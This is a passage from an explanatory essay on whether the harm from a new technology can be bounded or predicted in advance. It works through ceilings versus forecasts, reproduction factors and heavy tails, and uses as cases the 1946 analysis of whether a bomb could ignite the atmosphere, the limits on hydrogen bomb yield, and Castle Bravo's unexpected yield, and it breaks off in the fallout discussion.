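# Can the damage from a new technology be limited and predicted in advance?

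## What it means to put a limit on damage

A limit on damage is a claim, made in advance, that the harm from a technology will stay below some stated level. Physicists made one of the earliest such claims in the 1940s, when they calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Scientists, engineers and regulators have since asked similar questions about hydrogen bombs, nuclear reactors, particle colliders, laboratory-made organisms and AI models. The basis for their answers ranges from well-tested physics to little more than a guess, and people have used the word "limit" to mean several different things.

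The damage from an ordinary explosive is relatively easy to limit in advance, because its mass determines the most energy it can release. On 4 August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can also detonate, blew up in a warehouse in the port of Beirut. *Close-In Phenomenology of the Beirut Explosion* counts a tonne of ammonium nitrate as 0.70 tonnes of TNT. On that figure, the whole store could have released the equivalent of at most about 1,900 tonnes of TNT. Anyone who knew the mass could have calculated this maximum before the fire started. Rigby, Lodge and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using video footage*, timed the arrival of the shock wave at 38 positions in 16 videos from social media. They estimated the actual yield at 500 tonnes of TNT, with 1,120 as a reasonable upper limit. *Close-In Phenomenology*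 puts it at 820 tonnes, about 40% of the maximum, because the rest of the ammonium nitrate burned without detonating. The two estimates differ considerably, but both are far below the maximum calculated from the mass.

The damage from an infection can't be calculated from the first dose. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* includes a simulated outbreak among 50 people in which each case infects 1.5 others on average. The outbreak took hold and stopped only because the infection kept reaching people who had already had it. In a larger population, those blocked transmissions would have reached new people and the outbreak would have become an epidemic. But if the same chain of transmissions had started with person 36 in the simulation, only three people would have caught the disease, including person 36. The computer scientist Bill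 Joy had a similar worry about self-replicating robots and engineered organisms. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), while one robot can become many.

### A ceiling is one thing, a forecast another

An upper bound is a level that, according to some argument, the damage (or its probability) cannot exceed. Harm is open-ended when nobody has established an upper bound short of the loss of everything exposed to it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes the scope of a risk (how many people it threatens) from its intensity (how badly each of them fares). An open-ended harm may have a small scope, as when a fire threatens a single isolated village. When the scope is all of humanity, Bostrom argues, trial and error does not work because nobody is left to learn from the error.

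Even if the damage from a technology has no set limit, total destruction may still be unlikely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament to derive the chance that an engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would drive humanity to extinction. The chance is 0.2% based on forecasts from superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and 3.9% based on those from specialists in the field. Both groups expect such a pandemic to kill far fewer people than everyone, but their forecasts don't prove that it would.

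Whether damage has a ceiling and whether anyone can predict its size are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

The blast from a purpose-made TNT charge is limited and predictable. Engineers have tested charges from one kilogram to 400 tonnes and fitted a curve linking a charge's mass to the time at which the shock wave reaches a given distance. Rigby and colleagues used this curve to work out an explosion's yield from the soundtrack of a phone video.

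The day before the Beirut warehouse exploded, the possible damage was limited but hard to predict. The largest possible explosion was equivalent to about 1,900 tonnes of TNT, but the outcome could have been anything from a bad chemical fire to an explosion of that size. Even after the event, Rigby and colleagues first estimated 1,000 to 1,500 tonnes, then lowered the estimate because some of the videos they used had dropped frames.

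A harm can be open-ended and still fairly predictable. If each case of an infection causes 2.5 others on average, in a large, evenly mixed population that takes no precautions, and ten people bring it in, the chance that every chain of infection dies out early is 1/2.5¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. Otherwise, in the standard textbook model, about 89% of the population catches it. That forecast is precise, but it isn't a ceiling, because a more contagious strain would push the share closer to 100%.

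The damage from an animal virus that occasionally infects humans, and might adapt to spread between them, is open-ended and unpredictable. In *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009) modelled two routes to such adaptation, one with visible warning signs and one with almost none. They compared both with the more than 400 human cases of H5N1 bird flu recorded by then and found that the data could fit either route.

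### Bounds and estimates

An upper bound on the likelihood or size of a harm is a level the harm is unlikely to exceed. People often mistake it for a risk estimate, which is a best guess of the actual value. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be without making it very unlikely that *Homo sapiens* would have survived for at least 200,000 years, as it has. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 1.6 million. At 1 in 87,000, it is about 1 in 10. So the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. It could also be far lower, such as one in a billion, because the calculation only limits how high the risk can be.

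*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines the safety case for a particle collider. Physicists had used the survival of the Moon and the stars to derive upper bounds on the probability that the collider would destroy the Earth. Kent notes that these bounds are all consistent with a true risk of zero. He proposes that anyone who wants to rely on a bound alone should suppose the risk is exactly at the bound and ask whether they would still go ahead. This test can rule out experiments that are harmless, but if the bound is the only evidence available, it is hard to see what milder test would be honest. Kent allows that a bound too weak on its own may still help when combined with other arguments.

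### One use, all uses, and what comes after

A bound on risk also needs a unit, such as a period of time. The physicists whose work Kent examined put an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ (one in 50 million) on the risk from a ten-year run of the collider, and they concluded that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, so if the risk equalled the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

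The total probability of harm can be calculated from the probability for a single use, but the total damage may not follow from the damage of one use, because many uses together can cause harm that one cannot. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, estimates that a single nuclear weapon could kill thousands or even millions of people. In a war with hundreds or thousands of weapons, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, crops would fail, and famine could threaten billions, including people in countries that were not bombed. Joy gives the example of antibiotics, whose overuse has bred resistant bacteria, a harm that a safety trial of one course of treatment would not detect.

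The famine in Baum's account is also indirect damage, which reaches people through the climate, the food supply or the failure of institutions. A limit on direct damage rarely limits indirect damage too. Baum describes a proposal to cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles last five to ten years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without the particles, and the warming would hit a population already weakened by the first disaster. The chemistry of the particles can't be used to put a limit on that harm, because it depends on whether governments can keep a programme running through a crisis.

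### The reproduction factor

Chain reactions and epidemics are self-propagating processes, in which each event can cause more events of the same kind. Their growth depends on the reproduction factor, *k*, which is the average number of new events that each event causes. For reactors, *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, a US Department of Energy training text, defines it as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost in the generation before. Epidemiologists write it as *R* and count infections.

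When *k* is below 1, one initial event causes *k* further events on average, those cause *k*² more, and so on. The total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

A *k* of 0.5 gives 2 events in all, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100. The formula holds for both patients and neutrons. In DOE's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication*, a source of 1,000 neutrons per second in a shut-down reactor produces a neutron level of 2,500 when *k* is 0.6 and 71,400 when *k* is 0.986.

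The total climbs steeply as *k* nears 1, so a small error in *k* there produces a large error in the total. An analyst who puts *k* at 0.99 will underestimate the average total by a factor of ten if *k* is really 0.999, and will be wrong that there is a limit at all if it is really 1.01. The formula also gives only an average, and an individual chain can run much longer before it stops.

When *k* is above 1, growth compounds. With *k* = 2, a process that gets going produces about a thousand new events in its tenth generation and a billion in its thirtieth. The process may still die out early by chance. According to Arinaminpathy and McLean, a single case of an infection with *R* = 2 has an even chance of not starting an outbreak. Once the process is well under way, it stops only when something runs out, such as fuel or people who have not yet had the disease, or when someone intervenes. The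 intervention can be small. In the simulated outbreak among 50 people, isolating one infected person, number 49, would have spared four others.

*k* can also change. In Arinaminpathy and McLean's simulation, a virus starts with *R* = 0 in humans and reaches *R* = 2 after a few mutations.

### Heavy tails

Past events are a poor guide to future damage when the distribution of damage is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total. Suppose that of 1,000 accidents, 990 kill one person each, nine kill 100 each, and one kills 100,000. The largest accident causes 98% of the 101,890 deaths. The average is about 102 deaths per accident, but someone who had records of only the other 999 would calculate an average of 1.9.

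Arinaminpathy and McLean's simulations illustrate such a record. In one run of the route that gives little warning, the virus entered the human population 6,173 times and died out each time before a later introduction spread widely. Only 0.16% of the failed introductions, about ten, went beyond two cases. The mutation rates are illustrative, so the exact count means little, but an observer of the first six thousand introductions would have had almost no reason to expect one to spread widely.

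### What a limit can rest on

Arguments for a limit on damage draw on a fairly short list of grounds:

- Conservation of energy: an explosion cannot release more energy than its material contains.
- A process that dies out: if *k* is below 1, every chain ends, as with the "stuttering chains" of Nipah virus and H5N1 bird flu in *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*.
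- Exhaustion of a stock: even runaway growth must stop when the fuel, the food or the uninfected people are gone, though by then the loss may be close to total.
- A natural analogue: if nature has long run the same experiment without disaster, as cosmic rays have on the surface of the Moon, then the artificial version should be safe too.
- Past statistics: a long record without a catastrophe puts a cap on how frequent such catastrophes can be.
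- Tests: developers try the technology on a small scale or under containment and measure what happens.
- Expert judgement: someone who knows the field names a figure.

These grounds differ greatly in strength. The energy argument fails only if the mass estimate or the physics is wrong. The argument from *k* fails if *k* changes. A natural analogue has to match the experiment closely, and Kent points out that showing the match takes theoretical assumptions of its own. The natural process may also have happened too rarely to give a tight bound.

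Past statistics give only limited reassurance, and the limit can be calculated. Arinaminpathy and McLean calculated the highest probability of take-off per introduction that would still leave at least an even chance of seeing *N* failures in a row. For 100 failures, it is about 0.7%. This figure keeps shrinking as failures accumulate but never reaches zero, and each failure after the first hundred lowers it very little. A separate problem arises when the catastrophe would have killed the observers. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that the Earth's survival so far cannot by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare, because people can only find themselves on a planet that survived. The paper uses the ages of planets to avoid this problem, and concludes that such natural events happen at most once per billion years.

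A test covers only the conditions that the testers tried, and wider use may bring others. Expert judgement alone is even weaker. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the superforecasters' and specialists' answers to the same question differ by a factor of about twenty. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly put the risk of the first atomic bomb destroying the world at slightly under three in a million, but Kent could find nothing in the underlying analysis that would yield this number.

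Any argument that damage will be limited may contain a mistake, and *Probing the Improbable* (2008) shows that this possibility can far outweigh the stated risk. If the estimated chance of disaster is one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments is unsound, most of the remaining danger probably lies in the cases where the argument is wrong.

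## Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The mass of plutonium in an atomic bomb limits the energy the bomb itself can release, just as the mass of ammonium nitrate limited the explosion in Beirut. But it would not limit the total damage if the explosion also set off fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy kept the surrounding air hot enough for more nitrogen to fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

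The physicist Edward Teller raised this possibility at a meeting in Berkeley, California, in July 1942. Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski also attended, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, the head of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the two men talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that they needed more experiments. Bethe estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low, because the air around the bomb would not get hot or dense enough. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his estimate had no experimental support.

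Konopinski did the detailed work on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview, which the Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes, Bethe recalled that Teller gave Konopinski the problem at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski showed ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also reports that physicists knew this before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, on 16 July 1945.

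It is harder to say what the physicists had calculated before the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller reportedly wrote a report in 1943, but the one usually cited dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. In October 1945, Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions at the time of Trinity rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to emphasize the earlier uncertainty. At the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy New Mexico or the whole world. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last much longer than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

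### Energy gained and energy lost

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the 1946 Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They imagined a region of air at a very high temperature and compared how fast fusion would heat it with how fast radiation would cool it. They called the ratio of the cooling rate to the heating rate the "safety factor". It works like an inverted reproduction factor, since the burning can sustain itself only if the ratio falls below 1.

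Little was known about nitrogen fusion, so at every uncertain point "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" uses assumptions that exaggerate the danger.

They began with the energy from a single reaction. Two nitrogen nuclei could in principle merge completely into silicon, but this happens rarely, and the energy comes out as a gamma ray that would do nothing to keep the reaction going. Of the other outcomes, the most energetic produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts. They assumed every reaction released that much.

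Next they needed the cross-section, which is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Physicists measure it in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). They had no measurements, so they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, which gave 2 barns. They ran the calculation with this figure at all energies, ignoring the electric repulsion between nuclei. They also ran it with a cross-section that falls steeply at low energies, as the physicist George Gamow's theory predicts. At very high temperatures, the two versions give the same answer.

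The energy gained by each nucleus per second is then

½ × *n* × *σ* × *v* × *Q*,

where *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross-section, *v* is the average speed of one nucleus relative to another, and *Q* is the energy per reaction. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Physicists often state extreme temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature, *v* is about 19,000 kilometres per second. A nucleus would react after about 7 microseconds on average, and the gain works out at 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

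The losses come from electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and an electron emits X-rays when it swerves past a nucleus, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The calculation assumes that all the fusion energy goes to the nuclei first and reaches the electrons only later. This keeps the electrons cooler than the nuclei, so they radiate less, which again exaggerates the danger. The electrons' temperature is taken to be the one at which they radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

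At lower temperatures, the energy losses exceed the gains by a factor of thousands. The ratio falls as the air gets hotter, because fast nuclei overcome their repulsion much more easily. Just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, it reaches about 1.6, which means a nucleus would lose about 2.1 MeV for every 1.3 MeV it gained from fusion. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls this drop the only disquieting feature.

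They also considered two other kinds of reaction. A bomb over the ocean could raise clouds of steam, and hydrogen in the steam might react with nitrogen. Particles produced by fusion might also hit more nitrogen and start further reactions. Experiments had already shown that neutrons and alpha particles react with nitrogen at no more than about an eighth of a barn, even at the energies where they react most readily. They concluded that neither kind of reaction could add much to a figure that already assumed 2 barns.

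The margin of 1.6 would be gone if nitrogen released energy 1.6 times as fast as assumed, which seems like little room for error when the possible outcome is the end of the world. But the calculation already assumed that every collision led to fusion and that every fusion released 17.7 MeV, so a mistake in either assumption would most likely mean that the true margin was wider. Some other mistake, such as a wrong formula for the radiation, could still have narrowed it.

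### Could a bomb heat enough air?

The figure of 1.6 also depends on a large volume of air already being heated to over 100 billion degrees. Alpha particles from fusion carry much of the energy, and if they leave the hot region before slowing down, the reaction loses that energy. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that the hot region would need a radius of at least 57 metres to keep a substantial part of it.

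A sphere of air that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating it to 10 MeV takes about 7.5 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of plutonium or uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if it fissions completely. A bomb would therefore have to fission about 1.5 million kilograms, even if all its energy went into the sphere. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. The authors thought that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, so Trinity fell short by a factor of more than 100 million.

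Hydrogen bombs make this obstacle smaller. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" notes that a bomb burning deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because it would lose less of its energy as radiation. It also considers what would happen if nitrogen fusion produced carbon and oxygen nuclei instead of alpha particles. These nuclei carry more electric charge and slow down sooner, so a sphere with a radius of only 7 metres might be enough. Its volume is about 540 times smaller, so by the same arithmetic the energy needed drops from nearly 30,000 megatons of TNT to a little over 50, close to the yield of a bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

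That bomb was still far from meeting the required conditions. The air in a 7-metre sphere weighs less than two tonnes, and a bomb that powerful weighs many times more, so most of the heat would not go into the air. The carbon-and-oxygen reaction also releases less energy than the reaction in the main calculation, so the ratio of losses to gains is larger than 1.6. The argument from bomb size weakens as bombs improve, but the comparison of gains and losses holds for a bomb of any size.

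"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also argues that a bigger fire would lose energy faster. X-rays escape easily from a small region of hot air. In a larger region, they collide with hot electrons on the way out and on average gain energy from them, through a form of Compton scattering. In the paper's calculations, this loss would smother the burning within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

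In their summary, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller say that only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could reach the dangerous temperature. In the next sentence, they say that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even then. Wiescher and Langanke quote the first statement and take it to mean that larger bombs remained a potential danger, but the second contradicts that reading.

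### The temperature a bomb really reaches

Before LA-602 existed, the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs against ships in the Pacific, including one underwater. In March 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high-pressure physics, wrote to Bethe to ask whether the explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought any argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He also feared a public backlash against science if people later learned the safety case had been flimsy.

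Bethe (1946) answered such worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He started from the temperature that a bomb produces, rather than asking what would happen at any temperature. Most of a bomb's weight is casing, firing mechanism and other inert material, which absorbs heat. Bethe put the temperature of the surrounding air or water at around one million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in stars, the nuclear reactions in question take millions or billions of years to use up their fuel.

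Stars keep burning because their radiation takes so long to escape, but radiation escapes quickly from a small pocket of hot water. Bethe calculated that at 20 million degrees, the water would lose at least 10²⁶ times as much energy as it gained, and that at one million degrees the factor would be far larger. The 1.6 in LA-602 is misleading about how close anyone came to igniting the atmosphere, because it applies to a temperature roughly 100,000 times higher than the one Bethe expected a bomb to produce.

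Bethe also considered how he might be wrong. Theories often fail when physicists extend them to higher energies, but his calculation applied Gamow's theory at energies below those that laboratories normally used, where it had always agreed with experiments. Nuclei sometimes react unusually strongly at one energy, an effect called a resonance. Bethe allowed for the strongest resonance possible and still found no danger. He also argued that the elements in air and water are common in stars, which would already have burned them if they burned easily. He gave this argument less weight because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

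He thought that even improved bombs would probably be safe, but he did not claim that the result covered every future weapon. He called for a detailed new analysis before anyone tested an improved bomb.

### What the 1946 report left open

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were also less certain at the end of their report than in its summary. They had shown that a simple wave of burning would die out, but they allowed for a "distant possibility" that a more complicated kind of burning could keep going. They recommended further work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". They were warning readers about argument failure, the chance that their own reasoning was wrong.

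"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also warned that even if the reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock to the Earth and the radioactive contamination might still be catastrophic worldwide. If all the nitrogen within 300 metres fused at 17.7 MeV per reaction, it would release the energy of about 1.5 million megatons of TNT, some 30,000 times that of the largest bomb ever tested. Proof that the reaction would stop somewhere would therefore not have been enough to show that the world was safe. Safety also depended on the reaction never starting, and the paper argued that it would not start because it was impossible to heat enough air.

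### Where "three in a million" came from

The best-known number in this story, about three in a million, comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, not from LA-602. Compton recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that. By this account, the physicists then calculated a slightly lower chance, and the work went on. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the highest risk that Compton would accept was almost exactly the risk that they found.

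Bethe rejected the figure of three in a million in 1976, writing that there had never been any such probability because ignition was impossible. The method in LA-602 supports Kent's complaint that nothing in the underlying analysis yields such a figure. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, and a ratio of 1.6 does not correspond to any particular chance of disaster. Converting that ratio into a probability would require estimating how likely each input was to be wrong, and by how much, which LA-602 does not do.

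Teller gave his own figures in an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections. He described the original assurance as "one in a million" and said that later work had improved it to one in many trillions. He didn't explain how he derived either figure, and both are best read as expressions of his confidence. Bethe's "impossible" describes the physics better, but it leaves out the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which is the only part of the risk that a probability could usefully describe.

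### Later checks

The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted were done about a decade later. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who took the measurements, was not told directly why anyone wanted them. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

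In 1975, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley raised the question again in *The Ultimate Catastrophe*, published in the *Bulletin*. He repeated the three-in-a-million figure and asked for someone to redo the calculation on a modern computer. Bethe and the physicist Frank von Hippel both wrote dismissive replies, but Dudley seems to have got the recalculation he asked for. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published an analysis in *Physical Review A* concluding that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances.

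Weaver and Wood also considered what conditions would allow a bomb to ignite the ocean. In seawater, about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium, which fuses far more easily than ordinary hydrogen. If the proportion were one in 300, or 20 times higher, an explosion of 20 million megatons could ignite the ocean. That is about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. This result is more informative than simply calling ignition impossible, because it shows which conditions would have to change and by how much. Wood was a protégé of Teller's and Livermore is a weapons laboratory, so the check was not fully independent, but it appeared in an open journal where any physicist could look for errors.

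In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher gives the simpler explanation that the air is too thin to ignite. Even an atmosphere 100 times denser, like that of Venus, would be less dense than water, and underwater tests did not ignite the sea. He adds that people working on the early tests did not know how reliable their models were, but that the models were "pretty good" in hindsight.

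Better data have widened the original safety margin. Later measurements suggest that the cross-section for nitrogen fusion never exceeds about one barn, half of what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed. Wiescher and Langanke give no new value for the safety factor, but halving the cross-section halves the energy gained. If nothing else in the calculation changes, the factor's lowest value rises from 1.6 to at least 3.2.

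"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" considered neutrons only as a possible source of more energy for the fire and overlooked another reaction they cause in air. When a nitrogen nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can turn into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years and that plants and animals take up. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere's carbon.

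## How large a hydrogen bomb can be

Because the air does not burn, a bomb can release only the energy in its own fuel. A kilogram of deuterium that fuses completely releases about as much energy as 80,000 tonnes of TNT, compared with a little under 20,000 tonnes for a kilogram of uranium or plutonium that fissions completely. The largest possible explosion therefore depends on how much fuel a bomb can hold. A fission bomb can hold only a limited amount, because a large enough lump of plutonium starts a chain reaction by itself. Deuterium does not fuse until it is heated to many millions of degrees, so designers can add as much as they like.

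In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) replied that once somebody had worked out how to ignite the fuel, there would be "no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" except the difficulty of delivering it. The fuel, deuterium, was cheap, and both the energy and the radioactive products would grow in proportion to the amount used. The members thought an aircraft might carry a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and they saw no technical limit on the damage from a bomb delivered by ship. They opposed the rush, and two of them, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote separately that a weapon without limits was "a danger to humanity as a whole".

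Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. A fission bomb sets off a separate stage of fusion fuel, and that stage can set off a larger one. *In Search of a Bigger Boom*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), cites the weapon designer Ted Taylor's recollection that people saw very early on that the number of stages had no theoretical limit. During the Second World War, Teller had reportedly kept a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard. He gave the delivery method for the largest as "Backyard", because it would probably have killed everyone on Earth wherever it was set off.

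In July 1954, Teller told the General Advisory Committee that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two devices. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons and would set off Sundial, which would yield 10,000. One member was shocked and said that Sundial would contaminate the Earth, while Rabi called the idea an advertising stunt. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), Livermore still worked on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956. The test never took place. In 1959, the US Air Force considered a 1,000-megaton weapon but put off a decision, partly because the lethal radioactivity might not stay inside the enemy's borders.

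The largest bomb ever exploded is the Soviet Tsar Bomba, which yielded 50 megatons on 30 October 1961. It weighed about 27 tonnes, and its full design yield was 100 megatons. At the same weight per megaton of design yield, Sundial would have weighed about 2,700 tonnes, far too much for any aircraft.

### Ten times the energy, twice the distance

A blast wave weakens as its energy spreads through a growing volume of air. The volume in which the blast exceeds a given pressure is roughly proportional to the yield, and volume grows as the cube of the radius. The radius *r* for that pressure therefore grows as the cube root of the yield *Y*:

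*r*₂ = *r*₁ × ∛(*Y*₂/*Y*₁).

The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. A 15-megaton bomb releases 1,000 times as much energy, but the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the same damage reaches 10 times as far and covers 100 times the area. Wellerstein estimates that a 10-megaton bomb causes medium blast damage up to 15 kilometres away. Scaling from that figure gives a radius of about 1.7 kilometres for 15 kilotons and 17 kilometres for 15 megatons, or areas of roughly 9 and 900 square kilometres.

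The weight of a bomb, by contrast, grows roughly in line with its yield, so one 100-megaton bomb weighs about as much as ten 10-megaton bombs. The large bomb damages about 4.6 times the area that one small bomb does, while the ten small bombs together damage ten times the area that one does, if the areas don't overlap. In general, splitting the same yield among *n* bombs multiplies the area damaged by blast by the cube root of *n*. This is a large part of why designers moved towards many smaller warheads. In 2021, the largest bomb in the US arsenal had less than a fortieth of the Tsar Bomba's yield.

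The cube-root law makes very large bombs a poor use of weight, but it doesn't limit the damage from an arsenal. An air force can destroy more with the same number of megatons by dividing them among smaller bombs.

Blast also has a physical limit, because the atmosphere is finite. If all of it were as dense as air at sea level, it would be only about 8 kilometres deep. In *Preliminary Survey of Physical Effects Produced by a Super Bomb*, the Los Alamos physicists Reines and Suydam (1949) estimated that a 40-megaton explosion would just be able to blow a hole through it. Above about 150 megatons, they estimated, much of the extra energy would escape upwards, and a blast pressure of one atmosphere would never reach much further than 11 kilometres. They called this a crude estimate.

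This limit does not apply to heat or nuclear radiation. Heat was already the greater danger to people outdoors. Reines and Suydam estimated that a 40-megaton bomb would kill them across about 50 square kilometres by blast and 2,300 by heat. Wellerstein cites a 1963 study of a 10,000-megaton bomb exploded 45 kilometres up, where there is hardly any air to carry a blast wave. The heat could start fires across an area 800 kilometres wide, about the size of France.

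### Castle Bravo

A planner can use these scaling laws to predict what a bomb of known yield will do, but in the early 1950s the designers could not reliably predict the yield. The General Advisory Committee had warned in 1949 that only a full test would show whether a hydrogen bomb design worked.

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a device called Castle Bravo on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive. It yielded 15 megatons, more than any other American test.

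The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers relied on lithium-6, which absorbs neutrons and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. They expected lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But the fast neutrons from fusion split lithium-7, which produced more tritium. The extra tritium led to more fusion, and the neutrons from that fusion split more of the uranium in the bomb. Uranium fission supplied about 10 of the 15 megatons.

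Some accounts say that the designers ignored lithium-7. In a reader discussion under *Castle Bravo revisited*, Wellerstein (2013) doubts this, because Los Alamos was already planning a test that relied on lithium-7 and must have made at least a rough estimate of how well it would burn. Either way, the range for Bravo was an estimate of what would probably happen and was not meant to cover the worst case for this poorly understood reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, by contrast, had assumed that nitrogen would fuse as readily as it possibly could.

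Bravo's yield did stay within the limit set by the fuel. The device weighed about 10.7 tonnes, and if all of that had been deuterium and every nucleus had fused, it would have released about 850 megatons. That is more than fifty times the actual yield, so this limit is little help in deciding how far away to put the ships. Counting only the fuel inside the device would give a lower limit, but the calculation would have to include the energy from all of that fuel reacting, including the lithium-7.

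Bravo was the first of six tests in a series called Operation Castle. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists the ranges that the designers gave before Bravo and the ones they gave after seeing its result (all in megatons):

| Test | Range before Bravo | Range after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 4–8 | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 1.5–7 | 1.5–15 | 11 |
| Koon | 0.33–2.5 | 0.33–4 | 0.11 |
| Union | 1–6 | 1–18 | 6.9 |
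| Yankee | – | 7.5–15 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1–2.5 | 1–5 | 1.69 |

Four of the five original yield ranges were wrong. Three tests exceeded their ranges, and Koon, which largely failed, fell below its range. After Bravo, the designers widened their ranges, and four of the five new ones contained the result. But the new range for Union ran from 1 to 18 megatons, which shows how uncertain the designers still were.

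The designers had also calculated a maximum above the published range. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes a radio message of 18 February 1954, eleven days before the test, in which Los Alamos gave an upper limit as high as 15 megatons. Los Alamos did not expect a yield that large but thought safety planners should allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test, had asked for such a figure. While he waited for it, he based the distances for aircraft and other safety measures on his own guess, which was even higher. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths. The actual yield was nearly twice the designers' ordinary maximum and equal to the upper limit they had calculated for safety.

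### Why the fallout reached people

Even a correct estimate of the maximum yield did not protect the islanders, because most of the harm came from fallout. The explosion threw up pulverised coral mixed with radioactive fission products. Coral breaks into grains heavy enough to fall back within hours, before most of the radioactivity has decayed.

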